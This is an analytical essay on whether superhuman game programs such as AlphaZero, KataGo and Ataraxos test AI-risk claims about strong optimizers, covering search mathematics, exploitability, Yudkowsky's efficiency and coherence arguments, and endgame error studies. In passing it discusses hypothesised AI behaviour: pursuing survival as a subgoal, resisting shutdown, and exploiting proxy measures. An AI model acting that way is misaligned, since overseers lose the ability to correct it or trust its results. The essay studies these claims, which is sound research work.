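# Superhuman game-playing systems as tests of claims about superhuman optimizers

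## Superhuman game programs and the claims they might test

A superhuman game program plays a game better than the best human players, on average and under ordinary match conditions. It need not be perfect or unbeatable. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and programs kept improving over the next two decades. Programs beat top human players at Go and no-limit poker in the 2010s.

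Such programs are optimizers, meaning that they select actions or policies because those score highly on some measure. A chess program, for example, selects moves because they score highly on an estimate of the final result. Theorists of AI risk make several claims about what very strong optimizers do. The usual reply to contrary evidence from existing systems is that these claims concern superintelligence, which does not exist yet. But very strong optimizers already exist for chess, Go and poker, and anyone with a decent computer can run one. Their behaviour bears on the claims unless there is a specific reason why it doesn't.

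### Where the claims come from

Many claims about superhuman optimizers come from agent foundations, research that studies idealized agents mathematically in order to understand very capable AI. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, set out a programme for this research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, using computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealized solution, which is to lay out the whole tree of possible continuations and work backwards from the ends. Nobody can build that tree, but it defines what a practical chess program should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein want the same kind of foundation for general intelligence. They think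 researchers can already work out precisely what problem a smarter-than-human system should solve. They write that explaining why a particular practical system solves it must wait until such systems exist.

A more recent programme, *Our research agenda*, similarly favours mathematical tools over experiments with existing models. It also calls the field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that researchers have yet to agree on definitions or on what would count as success.

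Four claims are at issue here.

- A very strong optimizer makes no errors that a human can foresee; in the words of Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment theory, "An efficient agent never makes a mistake you can predict."
- It looks coherent: its judgments and choices fit together as probability theory and expected-utility theory require.
- It exploits proxies, so if its designers score it on a measurable stand-in for what they want, it raises the score at the expense of the thing they wanted.
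- It pursues instrumental subgoals, such as resources or its own survival, because these help with nearly any final goal.

Thane Ruthenis made the case for waiting in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (December 2023), which focused on evidence from language models. He wrote that the classic arguments concern systems that model the world and act in it as people do, but with inhuman processing power and values. In his view, good behavior from present AI only shows that it is a different kind of system. When a commenter objected that careful experiments on present systems should yield significant data, Ruthenis conceded that his title was overstated but kept his core point. A similar objection to evidence from game programs, the narrowness objection, is that a program confined to one domain cannot test claims about superintelligence.

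### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero, from the company DeepMind, is the natural program to examine because so many later systems copy its design. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the algorithm in full. The algorithm has a neural network, a search, and a training loop that connects the two.

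The network takes a board position $s$ and returns two things:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The vector $\mathbf{p}$ gives a probability to every move, and $v$ estimates the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. People often call these two functions the policy network and the value network, though in AlphaZero they are two outputs of one network. For chess, $\mathbf{p}$ covers 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero. The designers supplied the rules of the game and a grid-shaped encoding of the board, but no piece values, opening book or human games.

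AlphaZero uses $\mathbf{p}$ to guide a tree search, rather than simply making the move with the highest probability. The search consists of many short simulations that all start at the current position and follow the same steps.

1. Selection. From the current position, follow moves down the tree of positions already examined, at each point taking the move with the highest score under the rule below, until the path arrives at a position not yet in the tree.
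2. Expansion and evaluation. Add that position to the tree and run the network on it once, which gives move probabilities for its continuations and a value $v$ for the position itself.
3. Backup. Carry $v$ back up the path, updating the average value and the visit count of every move along it. The two players want opposite things, so the value changes sign at each turn, as *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) spells out.

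The selection rule gives move $a$ in position $s$ the score

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average value found so far below that move, $P(s,a)$ is the network's probability for it, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that have gone through it. The sum under the root is the total number of visits to all the moves in the position. The score is a value estimate plus an exploration bonus that shrinks as the move is visited more. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the network's probability in the bonus directs the search toward promising moves, while the visit count directs it toward neglected ones. The factor $c$ is nearly constant. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) lists the constants it took from AlphaZero for board games. With these,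 $c$ starts at 1.25 and grows by only about 0.04 after 800 visits.

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the 2018 journal version by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, illustrates AlphaZero's search with a position from a game against the chess program Stockfish. AlphaZero had White, and Black had just moved the queen to f8. The paper shows the search tree after 100 simulations, then 1,000, and so on up to a million. The search explored pushing a pawn to c6, and AlphaZero eventually pushed a pawn to d5.

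Here is the arithmetic behind such a switch, using invented numbers and values rescaled so that a loss is 0 and a win is 1. Suppose that after 100 simulations c6 has a network probability of 0.5, 70 visits and an average value of 0.60, while d5 has a probability of 0.2, 10 visits and an average of 0.58. The bonus for c6 is 1.25 × 0.5 × 10/71, or about 0.09, for a total of 0.69. The bonus for d5 is 1.25 × 0.2 × 10/11, or about 0.23, for a total of 0.81. So d5 gets the next simulation even though its average is lower, because it has had far fewer visits. If the new position at the end of that path evaluates to 0.69, the average for d5 rises to 0.59, its visits rise to 11, and its bonus falls to 0.21. If good evaluations continue, d5 keeps getting simulations and eventually overtakes c6. If they turn bad, the shrinking bonus can't keep d5 ahead for long.

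When the simulations run out, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. A high visit count means that the move's average value stayed high over many simulations, whereas a high average alone can come from one lucky evaluation.

This search also differs from the one in traditional chess programs such as the 2017 version of Stockfish, which used hand-built evaluation formulas and alpha-beta search. Alpha-beta search assumes best play by both sides and skips branches that provably cannot affect the result. One wrong evaluation can then propagate to the top of the tree. Silver and colleagues argued that AlphaZero's averaging lets many of the network's errors cancel out. AlphaZero also searches far fewer positions, about 60,000 a second in the 2018 chess match compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

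### How it learns

At the start of training the parameters are random, and so is the play. AlphaZero then plays itself, running 800 simulations for each move. During these self-play games it picks moves in proportion to their visit counts, with some random noise added to the probabilities at the top of the tree, so that unusual moves get tried. The rules settle the result $z$ at the end: −1, 0 or +1. Every position from the game then becomes a training example, and the program adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss

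$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

The vector $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ holds the share of visits that the search gave each move. The squared term pulls the value estimate toward the game's actual result. The middle term pulls the network's move probabilities toward the search's visit shares, and the last term keeps the parameters small (its $c$ is unrelated to the $c$ in the selection rule). The search plays better than the network alone because it looks ahead. Training makes the network better at predicting the search's results, so the next search starts from better predictions, and the cycle repeats. The 2017 version repeated this cycle over 44 million games of chess in nine hours, using several thousand of Google's specialised chips.

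AlphaZero contains two optimizers. The search selects moves because they score well on the value estimate, and training selects parameters because they score well on the loss. A claim about optimizers might hold for only one of them. Every result $z$ comes from a game between copies of the same program, so the loss doesn't measure play against other opponents, and training doesn't correct the network's errors in kinds of positions that self-play never reaches.

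The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one design can be both general and strong. The algorithm is general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network cannot play Go. In its 2018 announcement, *AlphaZero*, DeepMind said that systems with one highly developed skill often fail when the task changes slightly, and listed this as an unsolved problem.

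### Which programs are superhuman

| Program | Game | Hidden information | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | chess | no | superhuman |
| AlphaZero | chess, shogi, Go | no | superhuman |
| MuZero | chess, shogi, Go | no | superhuman |
| KataGo | Go | no | superhuman |
| Libratus | two-player no-limit poker | yes | superhuman |
| Pluribus | six-player no-limit poker | yes | superhuman |
| Ataraxos | Stratego, Barrage Stratego | yes | superhuman since 2025 |
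| Obscuro | Fog of War chess | yes | superhuman since 2024 |
| Generals.io agent | Generals.io | yes | superhuman since 2026 |
| DeepNash | Stratego | yes | strong, not superhuman |
| Cicero | Diplomacy | private messages | strong, not superhuman |

The evidence that AlphaZero is superhuman is indirect, since its matches were against programs that had already surpassed people. MuZero reached the same level on board games using a learned model instead of the rules. KataGo is an open-source Go program with a design similar to AlphaZero's. Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, negotiates with human players in ordinary language. It did well in an online league, but nobody has shown it to be better than the best humans.

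Stratego's place on the list changed recently. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than $10^{33}$ possible ways, and for years the methods that had worked in poker could not handle that much hidden information. In 2022 DeepNash, described in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), reached the top three on the online platform Gravon; *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts it third. No Stratego program did better until Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) presented Ataraxos in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. Ataraxos, which cost a few thousand dollars to train, beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws. It has also beaten top humans at Barrage, a variant with eight pieces a side. The team's programs for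 the card games Hanabi and *dou dizhu* also set records, but against other programs, so they don't belong in the table.

Obscuro plays Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their own pieces can reach. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports that in 2024 it won 16 of 20 fast games against the top-ranked player and lost 4. This is enough to call it superhuman, though twenty games against one opponent are limited evidence. There is more evidence for an agent that plays Generals.io, a real-time online strategy game. Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained it for a week on four graphics processors (*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). It topped all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. It still lost about a quarter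 of its games against the first and over a third against the second, which is compatible with being superhuman.

### Winning on average and being hard to exploit

Match scores measure average strength against the opponents who turned up. Exploitability measures how much a best-responding opponent, one who plays the most damaging strategy possible, gains against a given strategy beyond the value of the game. The value is what a player can guarantee with perfect play. For a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss,

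$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma) = v^* - \min_{\tau} u(\sigma, \tau)$$

where $v^*$ is the value of the game to the player using strategy $\sigma$, and $u(\sigma,\tau)$ is that player's expected payoff against an opponent using $\tau$.

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the value of the game is 0. A player who chooses each option a third of the time breaks even against everybody, so their exploitability is 0. If a player chooses rock half the time and splits the rest evenly, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and draws a quarter, so the player's exploitability is 0.25 a round. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible. But in a group where everyone else favours scissors, the player who always plays rock would have the best record, while the unexploitable player would have an average one.

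A long run of wins over the best humans does not set an upper limit on a program's exploitability. Niemeijer's match against Ataraxos partly tested this. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned $100 for every win. He found no reliable weakness, but one person playing twenty games is a poor substitute for a best response. Exploitability is also harder to define in games with three or more players, such as those Pluribus and Cicero play, because the other players can gang up and the game has no single value.

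### When a result tests a claim

A result tests a claim only if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false, or the other way round. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

The odds that the claim is true after the result equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

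The claim that very strong optimizers make no errors a human can foresee can be applied to the strongest Go programs. AlphaZero's victories hardly test it, because a program could win all those games with or without a predictable flaw. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, is therefore close to 1. Finding a plan that repeatedly beats a superhuman Go program would be stronger evidence. If the chance of finding one is, for illustration, 5% if the claim is true and 50% if it is false, the ratio is 0.1. After such a discovery, a person who had given the claim odds of 3 to 1, or 75%, should lower them to 0.3 to 1, or about 23%.

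Some apparent refutations also have a likelihood ratio near 1. For example, no chess program has ever resisted being switched off. Arbital links such resistance to a world-model that includes the system itself, its hardware and its off-switch, and it compares chess and Go programs to bees that build hives and beavers that build dams, each capable at one thing. On that account, a chess program would not resist shutdown whether or not the claim about instrumental subgoals is true. A fair test has to look for subgoals that a program could represent, which means subgoals inside the game.

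A defender may answer that the claim about foreseeable errors doesn't apply to Go programs. Then the beaten program has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is no evidence either way, and so does every impressive thing a Go program does. Theorists don't always accept that the impressive results are irrelevant too. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the danger of unexpected shortcuts with a simple evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to build an oscillator but instead turned circuit-board tracks into a radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers. That algorithm was far narrower than AlphaZero. If it counts as evidence when it fits the theory, a Go program has to count when it doesn't, unless the two cases differ in some relevant way.

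## What the theory predicts of a player stronger than any human

Whether a beaten Go program counts against the theory depends on exactly what the theorists claimed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used Arbital in the mid-2010s to set out the claims about foreseeable errors and coherence. He used chess programs as an example and stated conditions under which the claims could fail.

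### Efficiency

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent efficient, relative to an observer and within a domain, if it never makes a real error that the observer can systematically predict. An efficient agent can still make errors, even big ones, as long as the observer can't predict their direction. The same chess program can therefore be efficient relative to a beginner but not relative to a world champion.

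Epistemic efficiency concerns beliefs. It means that the observer can't predict a directional bias in the agent's estimates. In symbols, if $\hat{x}$ is the agent's estimate of some quantity $x$, and $I$ is everything the observer knows, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{x} - x \mid I] = 0$$

Yudkowsky's example is the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence wouldn't know the exact number, but nobody should expect its guess to be 10% too high. Any reasoning that revealed the overestimate to a person would also be available to the superintelligence, which could correct its guess.

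Instrumental efficiency concerns choices. The agent's strategy does at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy the observer can think of:

$$\mathbb{E}[U(\pi_{\text{agent}}) \mid I] \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{obs}}} \mathbb{E}[U(\pi) \mid I]$$

The agent's utility $U$ assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it, and $\Pi_{\text{obs}}$ is the set of strategies the observer can conceive of. For a chess program, $U$ is the result of the game.

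Yudkowsky mostly uses this to correct other people's predictions. For example, someone might predict that a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, will follow plan X. If someone else can think of a plan Y that yields more paperclips, the prediction is probably wrong. If the maximizer follows X anyway, either Y had a hidden flaw or X will turn out better than it looked.

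Yudkowsky's analogy for epistemic efficiency is the stock market. Anyone who claims a reliable method for predicting 10% moves in the share prices of S&P 500 companies over a month is almost certainly mistaken. Prices sometimes crash, so the market can be wrong, but people can't reliably predict when. Yudkowsky wants people to be as sceptical of a claim to out-guess an efficient agent as they'd be of an uncle who boasts about his profits on General Motors stock. The analogy doesn't extend to choices, because a market price doesn't select a plan. Nobody knows how to use a market to design a nuclear plant so well that no outsider could improve on it.

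The definition of efficiency already requires an agent to consider every hypothesis and strategy that people can. One comment under the Arbital page gives a short proof that such an agent would be efficient. Suppose that a superintelligence corrects any bias it knows about, and that it is better than people at predicting its own remaining errors. Then it could predict any error that people could predict, and would already have corrected it.

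The proof works for a superintelligence because the commenter defines superintelligence to include skill at predicting one's own errors. Whether a game program has that skill is an open question. AlphaZero has no component that studies its own mistakes, and its search and training correct only some of them.

### Predicting the win without predicting the moves

Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* compares a chess engine from 1985 with one from 2015. The 1985 engine might lose to a fairly strong amateur, and a person could notice quirks in its play, such as moving the queen more often than winning required. A person without a computer could not find such quirks in the 2015 engine. As far as that person can tell, it moves a pawn only when doing so probably leads to a win. If a move looks bad, they should conclude that the engine has found something they missed, or that the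 move they preferred was worse than they thought.

Yudkowsky describes such an agent by imagining a time machine attached to an output channel. It checks how the future would turn out for every possible output and emits the one that leads to the most paperclips, or in chess to a win. The time machine is far stronger than any real agent, since it could emit the key to a 4096-bit cipher without doing any codebreaking. Yudkowsky uses it to stop people from imagining that they could talk a paperclip maximizer into trading with humans, not as a guide to capabilities. The claim about the 2015 engine is only that an unaided person can't predict any systematic difference between its moves and the time machine's.

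In March 2016 AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that preceded AlphaZero, played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, applied the same idea to AlphaGo. He argued that the probability a watcher gives to each next move should equal their probability that the move leads to a win. These probabilities will usually be spread over several moves, because a watcher who knew exactly where AlphaGo would play would be as good at Go as AlphaGo. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. A watcher can have this uncertainty and still be confident about the result. For example, they might give each of five equally good-looking moves a 20% chance and be 99% sure that the program will win.

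Vingean uncertainty also lets us define a quirk. Suppose a watcher judges that a queen move is best in 25% of positions of a certain kind, but the engine moves its queen in 40% of them. The watcher has found an inefficiency if the extra queen moves lose games, but has misjudged the positions if they win.

Yudkowsky wrote most of the post after AlphaGo's second win, and responded "Ha ha" to several professionals' view that it had made mistakes. After AlphaGo played some strange moves and lost the fourth game, he added a note saying that the loss had at least partly invalidated the post. He now thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for people to understand but a few were actually stupid. He also suggested that the stage at which a machine is partly superhuman but has flaws a person can exploit might be wider than he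 had supposed.

He did not withdraw his claim about chess. He wrote that engines had moved past the flawed stage years before, and that not even the smartest human could see a flaw in their play unaided. The Arbital page makes a weaker claim. According to that page, even modern engines are not yet so advanced that every apparent mistake must be secretly clever, and they are efficient only relative to an ordinary person, not an International Grandmaster with hours to think. A grandmaster who correctly and repeatedly identified an engine's mistakes in 2016 would therefore have refuted his post but not the Arbital page.

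### Apparent coherence

Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* begins its argument for coherence with a person who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and will pay $50 for a taxi each time. After three rides they are back in Berkeley and $150 poorer. If they want money, or anything money can buy, they would have done better to stay in Berkeley. Yudkowsky credits an earlier version of the argument to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro.

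No utility function can describe these preferences. It would have to give San Francisco a higher number than Berkeley, San Jose a higher number than San Francisco, and Berkeley a higher number than San Jose, which would make Berkeley's number higher than itself.

People also violate expected-utility theory in less obvious ways. Offered either $1 million for certain or a 90% chance of $5 million, most people take the certain million. Offered either a 10% chance of $1 million or a 9% chance of $5 million, most take the 9% chance. This is a simplified version of the Allais paradox. If getting nothing has utility 0, the two preferences require

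$$u(1\text{M}) > 0.9\,u(5\text{M}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.09\,u(5\text{M}) > 0.1\,u(1\text{M})$$

Multiplying the inequality on the right by ten gives $0.9\,u(5\text{M}) > u(1\text{M})$, which contradicts the one on the left.

Yudkowsky shows how this can also lose a person money. Suppose two ten-sided dice decide the 10% and 9% gambles, and both gambles pay nothing unless the first die shows a 9. A switch determines which gamble the person gets, and they pay a penny to move it from the 10% gamble to the 9% one. If the first die then shows a 9, the choice is between a certain million and a 90% chance of five million, so they pay another penny to move the switch back, losing two cents in total with the switch where it started.

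A family of theorems generalizes these examples by showing that an agent that no consistent set of probabilities and utilities can describe will, in some situation, accept a plainly worse result than it could have had. Critics dispute how much such theorems imply about real agents. Yudkowsky next argues that a process that makes agents better at getting what they want will tend to remove habits that obviously waste resources, and that this requires no knowledge of the theorems. A person can notice that they paid $150 to go in a circle. A programmer can notice an AI doing the same, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) will favour a policy that skips the taxis.

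The theory implies that people won't be able to predict any large incoherence in a sufficiently optimized agent. If an incoherence is simple enough for a human to work out in advance, the agent can find it with little effort, and if it is also large enough for people to care about, it harms the agent's results enough to be worth fixing.

The word "appear" in the title matters because perfect coherence takes too much computation. Probability theory says that A and B together can't be more probable than A alone. But an agent might give a difficult mathematical statement A a 30% chance of being true, then give 60% to A together with B, a lemma that suggests how to prove A. The two answers are incoherent, since the agent got no new outside evidence between them. Yudkowsky hopes a future theory of bounded rationality will establish which of these lapses a good reasoner may have. Nobody has that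 theory, so he bases the practical conclusions on the claim that humans can't predict large violations of coherence.

He lists several ways even this could fail. An incoherence might be harmless, so that the agent has no reason to use computing power to remove it. The process that produced the agent might overlook one kind of incoherence. There might be something better than probability theory and expected utility that nobody has discovered. Or somebody might "brute force" intelligence by running known algorithms with enormous computing power, while preventing the system from modifying itself or building other agents.

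Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* claims that an agent powerful enough to matter for humanity's survival will have been subject to "strong, general optimization pressures". Yudkowsky took the brute-force alternative seriously and gave this claim a probability of 75%. He argued that the practical routes to such a powerful agent involve these pressures, and that the agent would apply them to itself afterwards. A brute-force agent would have to avoid both its creators' optimization pressures and its own. The 75% covers only this premise of the argument for coherence. If the rest of the argument has, say, a 90% chance of holding, the whole argument supports coherence with a probability of about 68%, though an agent could also become coherent for some other reason.

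It isn't clear what "optimized" means here. Known algorithms are already highly optimized in one sense. Dijkstra's algorithm, for instance, finds the shortest route through a network very efficiently. Someone who takes the claim to mean only that nobody will stumble on a powerful agent by accident might give it a probability above 95%.

AlphaZero closely fits the description of brute force. It runs a fixed, published algorithm with a great deal of computing power, and it can't rewrite itself. The optimization pressure on it was strong but hardly general. On a strict reading, then, the coherence claim doesn't cover AlphaZero. But Yudkowsky expects coherence because optimization removes habits that hurt performance, and self-play does penalize habits that lose games. His reasoning should at least predict coherent judgments about chess in the kinds of positions that training reaches.

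### Does anyone need efficiency?

Yudkowsky also used efficiency to argue that corporations are not superintelligences. A company's share price often jumps when it fires a chief executive whose mistakes the market had known about for years, so outsiders can predict a company's errors. One commenter on the Arbital page objected that this settles little, because few arguments about superintelligence rely on efficiency, and a system smarter than people in only some ways would raise most of the same problems. The commenter wrote that efficiency is sufficient for many interesting consequences but "not a necessary condition for almost anything," and that it even makes the safety problem easier to think about. The commenter was willing to start by assuming only something like efficiency relative to an average college graduate.

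The archived thread doesn't name its commenters, but the reply is most likely Yudkowsky's, because it defends the concept as its creator would. The commenter argues that we should expect efficiency given enough cognitive power, and that it has "understandable precedents in market prices and in superhuman game-playing." The commenter concedes that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs, but adds that an AI which is not efficient in any domain is irrelevant, because it couldn't even play superhuman chess.

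This last remark connects the theory to game programs more closely than the encyclopedia entry does, because it implies that a program can't be superhuman at chess without being efficient at chess. That doesn't follow, because a program can be stronger than every champion on average and still have a flaw that a person could learn to predict. If such programs exist, Yudkowsky loses one of his two precedents and the commenter's position becomes more plausible. That wouldn't reassure anyone worried about AI, since the commenter's point was that a system can be dangerous without being efficient.

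### What a program would have to do

An error counts against efficiency only if someone predicts it in advance, the program makes it repeatedly, and it leaves the program worse off by the program's own measure. In chess, for example, someone might predict that the engine will accept a certain pawn and lose its queen as a result, when declining the pawn would have kept the game level.

One loss isn't enough to show that a program is inefficient at its game. A program that loses 1% of its games against strong players will lose about one game in a hundred. But if a player announces a plan and then wins at least five games out of ten with it, luck is a poor explanation, because the probability of this at the usual rate is about one in 40 million. AlphaGo's fourth game was a single loss that nobody had predicted in detail, so it was only a warning that AlphaGo might not be efficient at Go. Repeated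 wins by amateurs using a known plan against a superhuman Go program are stronger evidence of inefficiency.

Efficiency is a weaker requirement than low exploitability. Exploitability measures what any opponent could gain, including a computer whose strategy no human could follow, while efficiency relative to humans counts only errors that people can foresee. A borderline case is one in which a computer finds a flaw and a person learns it, then plays alone. By the definition of efficiency, this counts against the program because the person can now predict the error. A defender could object that the time-machine page refers to people "without machine assistance."

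Coherence needs a different test, such as whether a program evaluates a Go position the same way after the board is rotated by 90 degrees, which changes nothing about the game. Suppose a program puts its own chance of winning at 70% in some position and at 50% in the rotated copy. Even someone who can't play Go can see that these numbers should match. To meet Yudkowsky's conditions, they would also have to say in advance which kinds of position produce a large mismatch, and the mismatch would have to make the program play worse. This can happen if the program is choosing between a move into this position and another move that it rates at 60%. It will then enter the position on one board and avoid it on the other, and one of those choices is a mistake unless the two options are exactly equal.

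A program can pass this test and still fail the test for efficiency. For example, a program that overrated queens by the same amount in every position might have perfectly consistent judgments, but people could still predict its errors.

The exceptions differ in whether a judge could rule on them before seeing the result.

| Exception | Claim | When a judge could rule on it |
|---|---|---|
| The observer is an expert | efficiency | before the test |
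| The observer had a computer's help | efficiency | before, if the test's rules cover help with preparation |
| The apparent mistake was secretly clever | efficiency | afterwards, from the results of play |
| Programs are not yet advanced enough | efficiency | afterwards, unless someone names the required strength |
| The system is a product of brute force | coherence | before, from the design |
| The incoherence is harmless | coherence | afterwards, unless someone says what counts as harm |
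| This kind of optimization overlooks the incoherence | coherence | before, if someone derives the gap from the training method |
| Something better than probability theory exists | coherence | afterwards, if ever |

Claiming after the fact that a move was secretly clever does little harm, since enough games will show whether the move worked. The complaint that programs are not yet advanced enough is harder to deal with, because it can excuse any flaw in any program unless it states a level of strength. A judge can apply the brute-force objection before any test, but it excludes AlphaZero and everything built like it, including future systems that come from running a known training method on more computers.

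Before the fourth game, Yudkowsky inferred from AlphaGo's published design that it probably "acts as if it's playing another AlphaGo", because its training and its lookahead both assumed an opponent like itself. He could have used this to predict mistakes against opponents who play differently. Instead, he used it to argue that AlphaGo wasn't deliberately hiding its strength from Lee, and he called it "superhuman with bugs" only after it lost. That diagnosis may well have been correct, but someone who had expected efficient play from AlphaGo should still have lost some confidence in the claim.

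## How close superhuman play comes to perfect play

A program can beat every human and still play far from perfectly. A perfect player of chess or Go never makes a move that worsens the result they could have forced, such as by turning a win into a draw. The size of the gap between superhuman and perfect play matters for the claim about foreseeable errors, because a perfect program would make no errors.

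### Ratings compare players with each other

In the first chess match that Silver and colleagues reported, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish and lost none. It won 25 and drew 25 with White, and won 3 and drew 47 with Black. It lost 24 of another 1,200 games against Stockfish that started from popular human openings. In shogi, it lost eight of 100 games to the program Elmo.

The Elo system turns scores like these into ratings. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, then A's expected score per game is

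$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. AlphaZero scored 64 points out of 100 in the first match, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 rating points.

The Elo formula predicts that an amateur rated 1,100 would score about one point in 1.3 million games against Stockfish 14, which is rated about 3,549. The gap is 2,449 points. Dividing by 400 gives 6.12, and $10^{6.12}$ is about 1.3 million. Nobody has tested this prediction. Engines get their ratings mostly from playing other engines, and the prediction depends on combining many smaller rating gaps between players who do meet. At these odds, the amateur would probably be more likely to win because of a bug in the program than by playing well.

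Elo ratings also can't measure how far the best player is from perfect play. Chess is probably a draw with best play, though nobody has proved it. cosmobobak, who wrote one of the dozen strongest chess engines, estimates that Stockfish beats a copy of itself from the normal starting position in fewer than 1% of games. Engine tournaments therefore use openings that favour one side, and each pair of engines plays every opening twice, swapping colours.

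cosmobobak thinks Stockfish would easily draw against a perfect player that picks arbitrarily among the moves that keep the theoretical result, so the two would have almost the same rating. An exploiting player, who knows exactly how Stockfish behaves, could do much better by making theoretically losing moves that Stockfish would fail to punish. cosmobobak expects the exploiting player to beat Stockfish, and thinks its results against Stockfish would put it "likely thousands of Elo apart" from the arbitrary player.

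Some chess players believe that the best engines could already draw against any opponent, which would leave nothing to exploit. Researchers can calculate how far some poker strategies are from the optimum, but nobody can do this for full chess.

### Positions with known answers

Computers can work out perfect play for chess endings by retrograde analysis, which *Learning to Play* describes as working backwards from the end. The method starts with every checkmate. It then labels a position a win if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, and a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. This repeats until the labels stop changing, and the remaining positions are draws. Endgame tablebases hold the results for all chess positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings.

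Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used tablebases to grade Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design. They chose a set of three- and four-piece endings and tested the program on every position where at least one move would worsen the result. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, so a slow win counted as correct.

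In the four-piece endings, a network with hardly any training chose a wrong move in about 10% of 20.6 million positions. A fully trained network was wrong in 0.23%, and adding a search of 400 simulations reduced its errors to 714 positions, or about one in 29,000. With search, the trained network made no mistakes in three-piece endings.

The remaining mistakes occurred when the value network misjudged a position and the search was too shallow to correct it. In one position, two king moves won and a third only drew, but the network rated the position after the drawing move slightly higher. The program chose that move until it had run about 12,000 simulations and searched far enough ahead to correct the error. Tournament programs can avoid such mistakes by looking up positions in the tablebase.

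Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, sampled five-piece endings, which are about as simple as chess gets, and compared the two programs' networks without search. With a bishop and knight against a pawn, Leela's network gave up the win in 3.4% of winning positions and Stockfish's in 4.3%.

With a queen and rook against a single pawn, the Stockfish network rarely made errors, but in 87% of the positions where it did, its side was already attacking the pawn. Human players seldom miss the chance to take it. A person could learn to predict this sort of error, although search removed most of the errors in the four-piece endings where Sadmine and colleagues tried it.

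Superhuman play looks further from perfect in Go endgames. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tested KataGo on composed endgames made up of small, separate regions, which let an exact solver evaluate each region and combine the results. In 22 problems from a well-known book, White could win by half a point. KataGo found a winning move in about 74% of them with a search of 100 visits, and much larger searches did not reliably help. In one problem with a single winning move, KataGo eventually spent nearly all its visits on a losing move. Starting from an easier set of winning positions, it won 90.8% of its games against the solver.

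Husna and Müller did not compose these positions to resemble ordinary play. Half a point is the smallest possible margin, and KataGo would often reach the endgame with a larger lead. Still, the solver exposed mistakes that no one could have found from KataGo's results against humans. Husna and Müller also note that when researchers solved Awari, a board game of sowing and capturing seeds, two top programs previously considered almost perfect turned out to choose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

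In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) found a similar gap in Connect Four, which researchers solved decades ago. Their AlphaZero-style program matched the solver's choice on 78.5% of moves and played none of its 60 games perfectly. The solver ranks faster wins higher, so some of the mismatches may have been harmless, but others gave away the win. The program was small and nobody had shown it to be superhuman, so its errors are weaker evidence than KataGo's.

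Search can also amplify a mistake by the policy network. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a composed puzzle in which Leela missed a forced checkmate after examining 60 million positions. It traces part of the failure to the network, which assigned a probability of 15.8% to a tempting capture and 7.4% to a knight check that Leela needed to explore. 92.5% of the search then followed the capture.

### Nim and the parity problem

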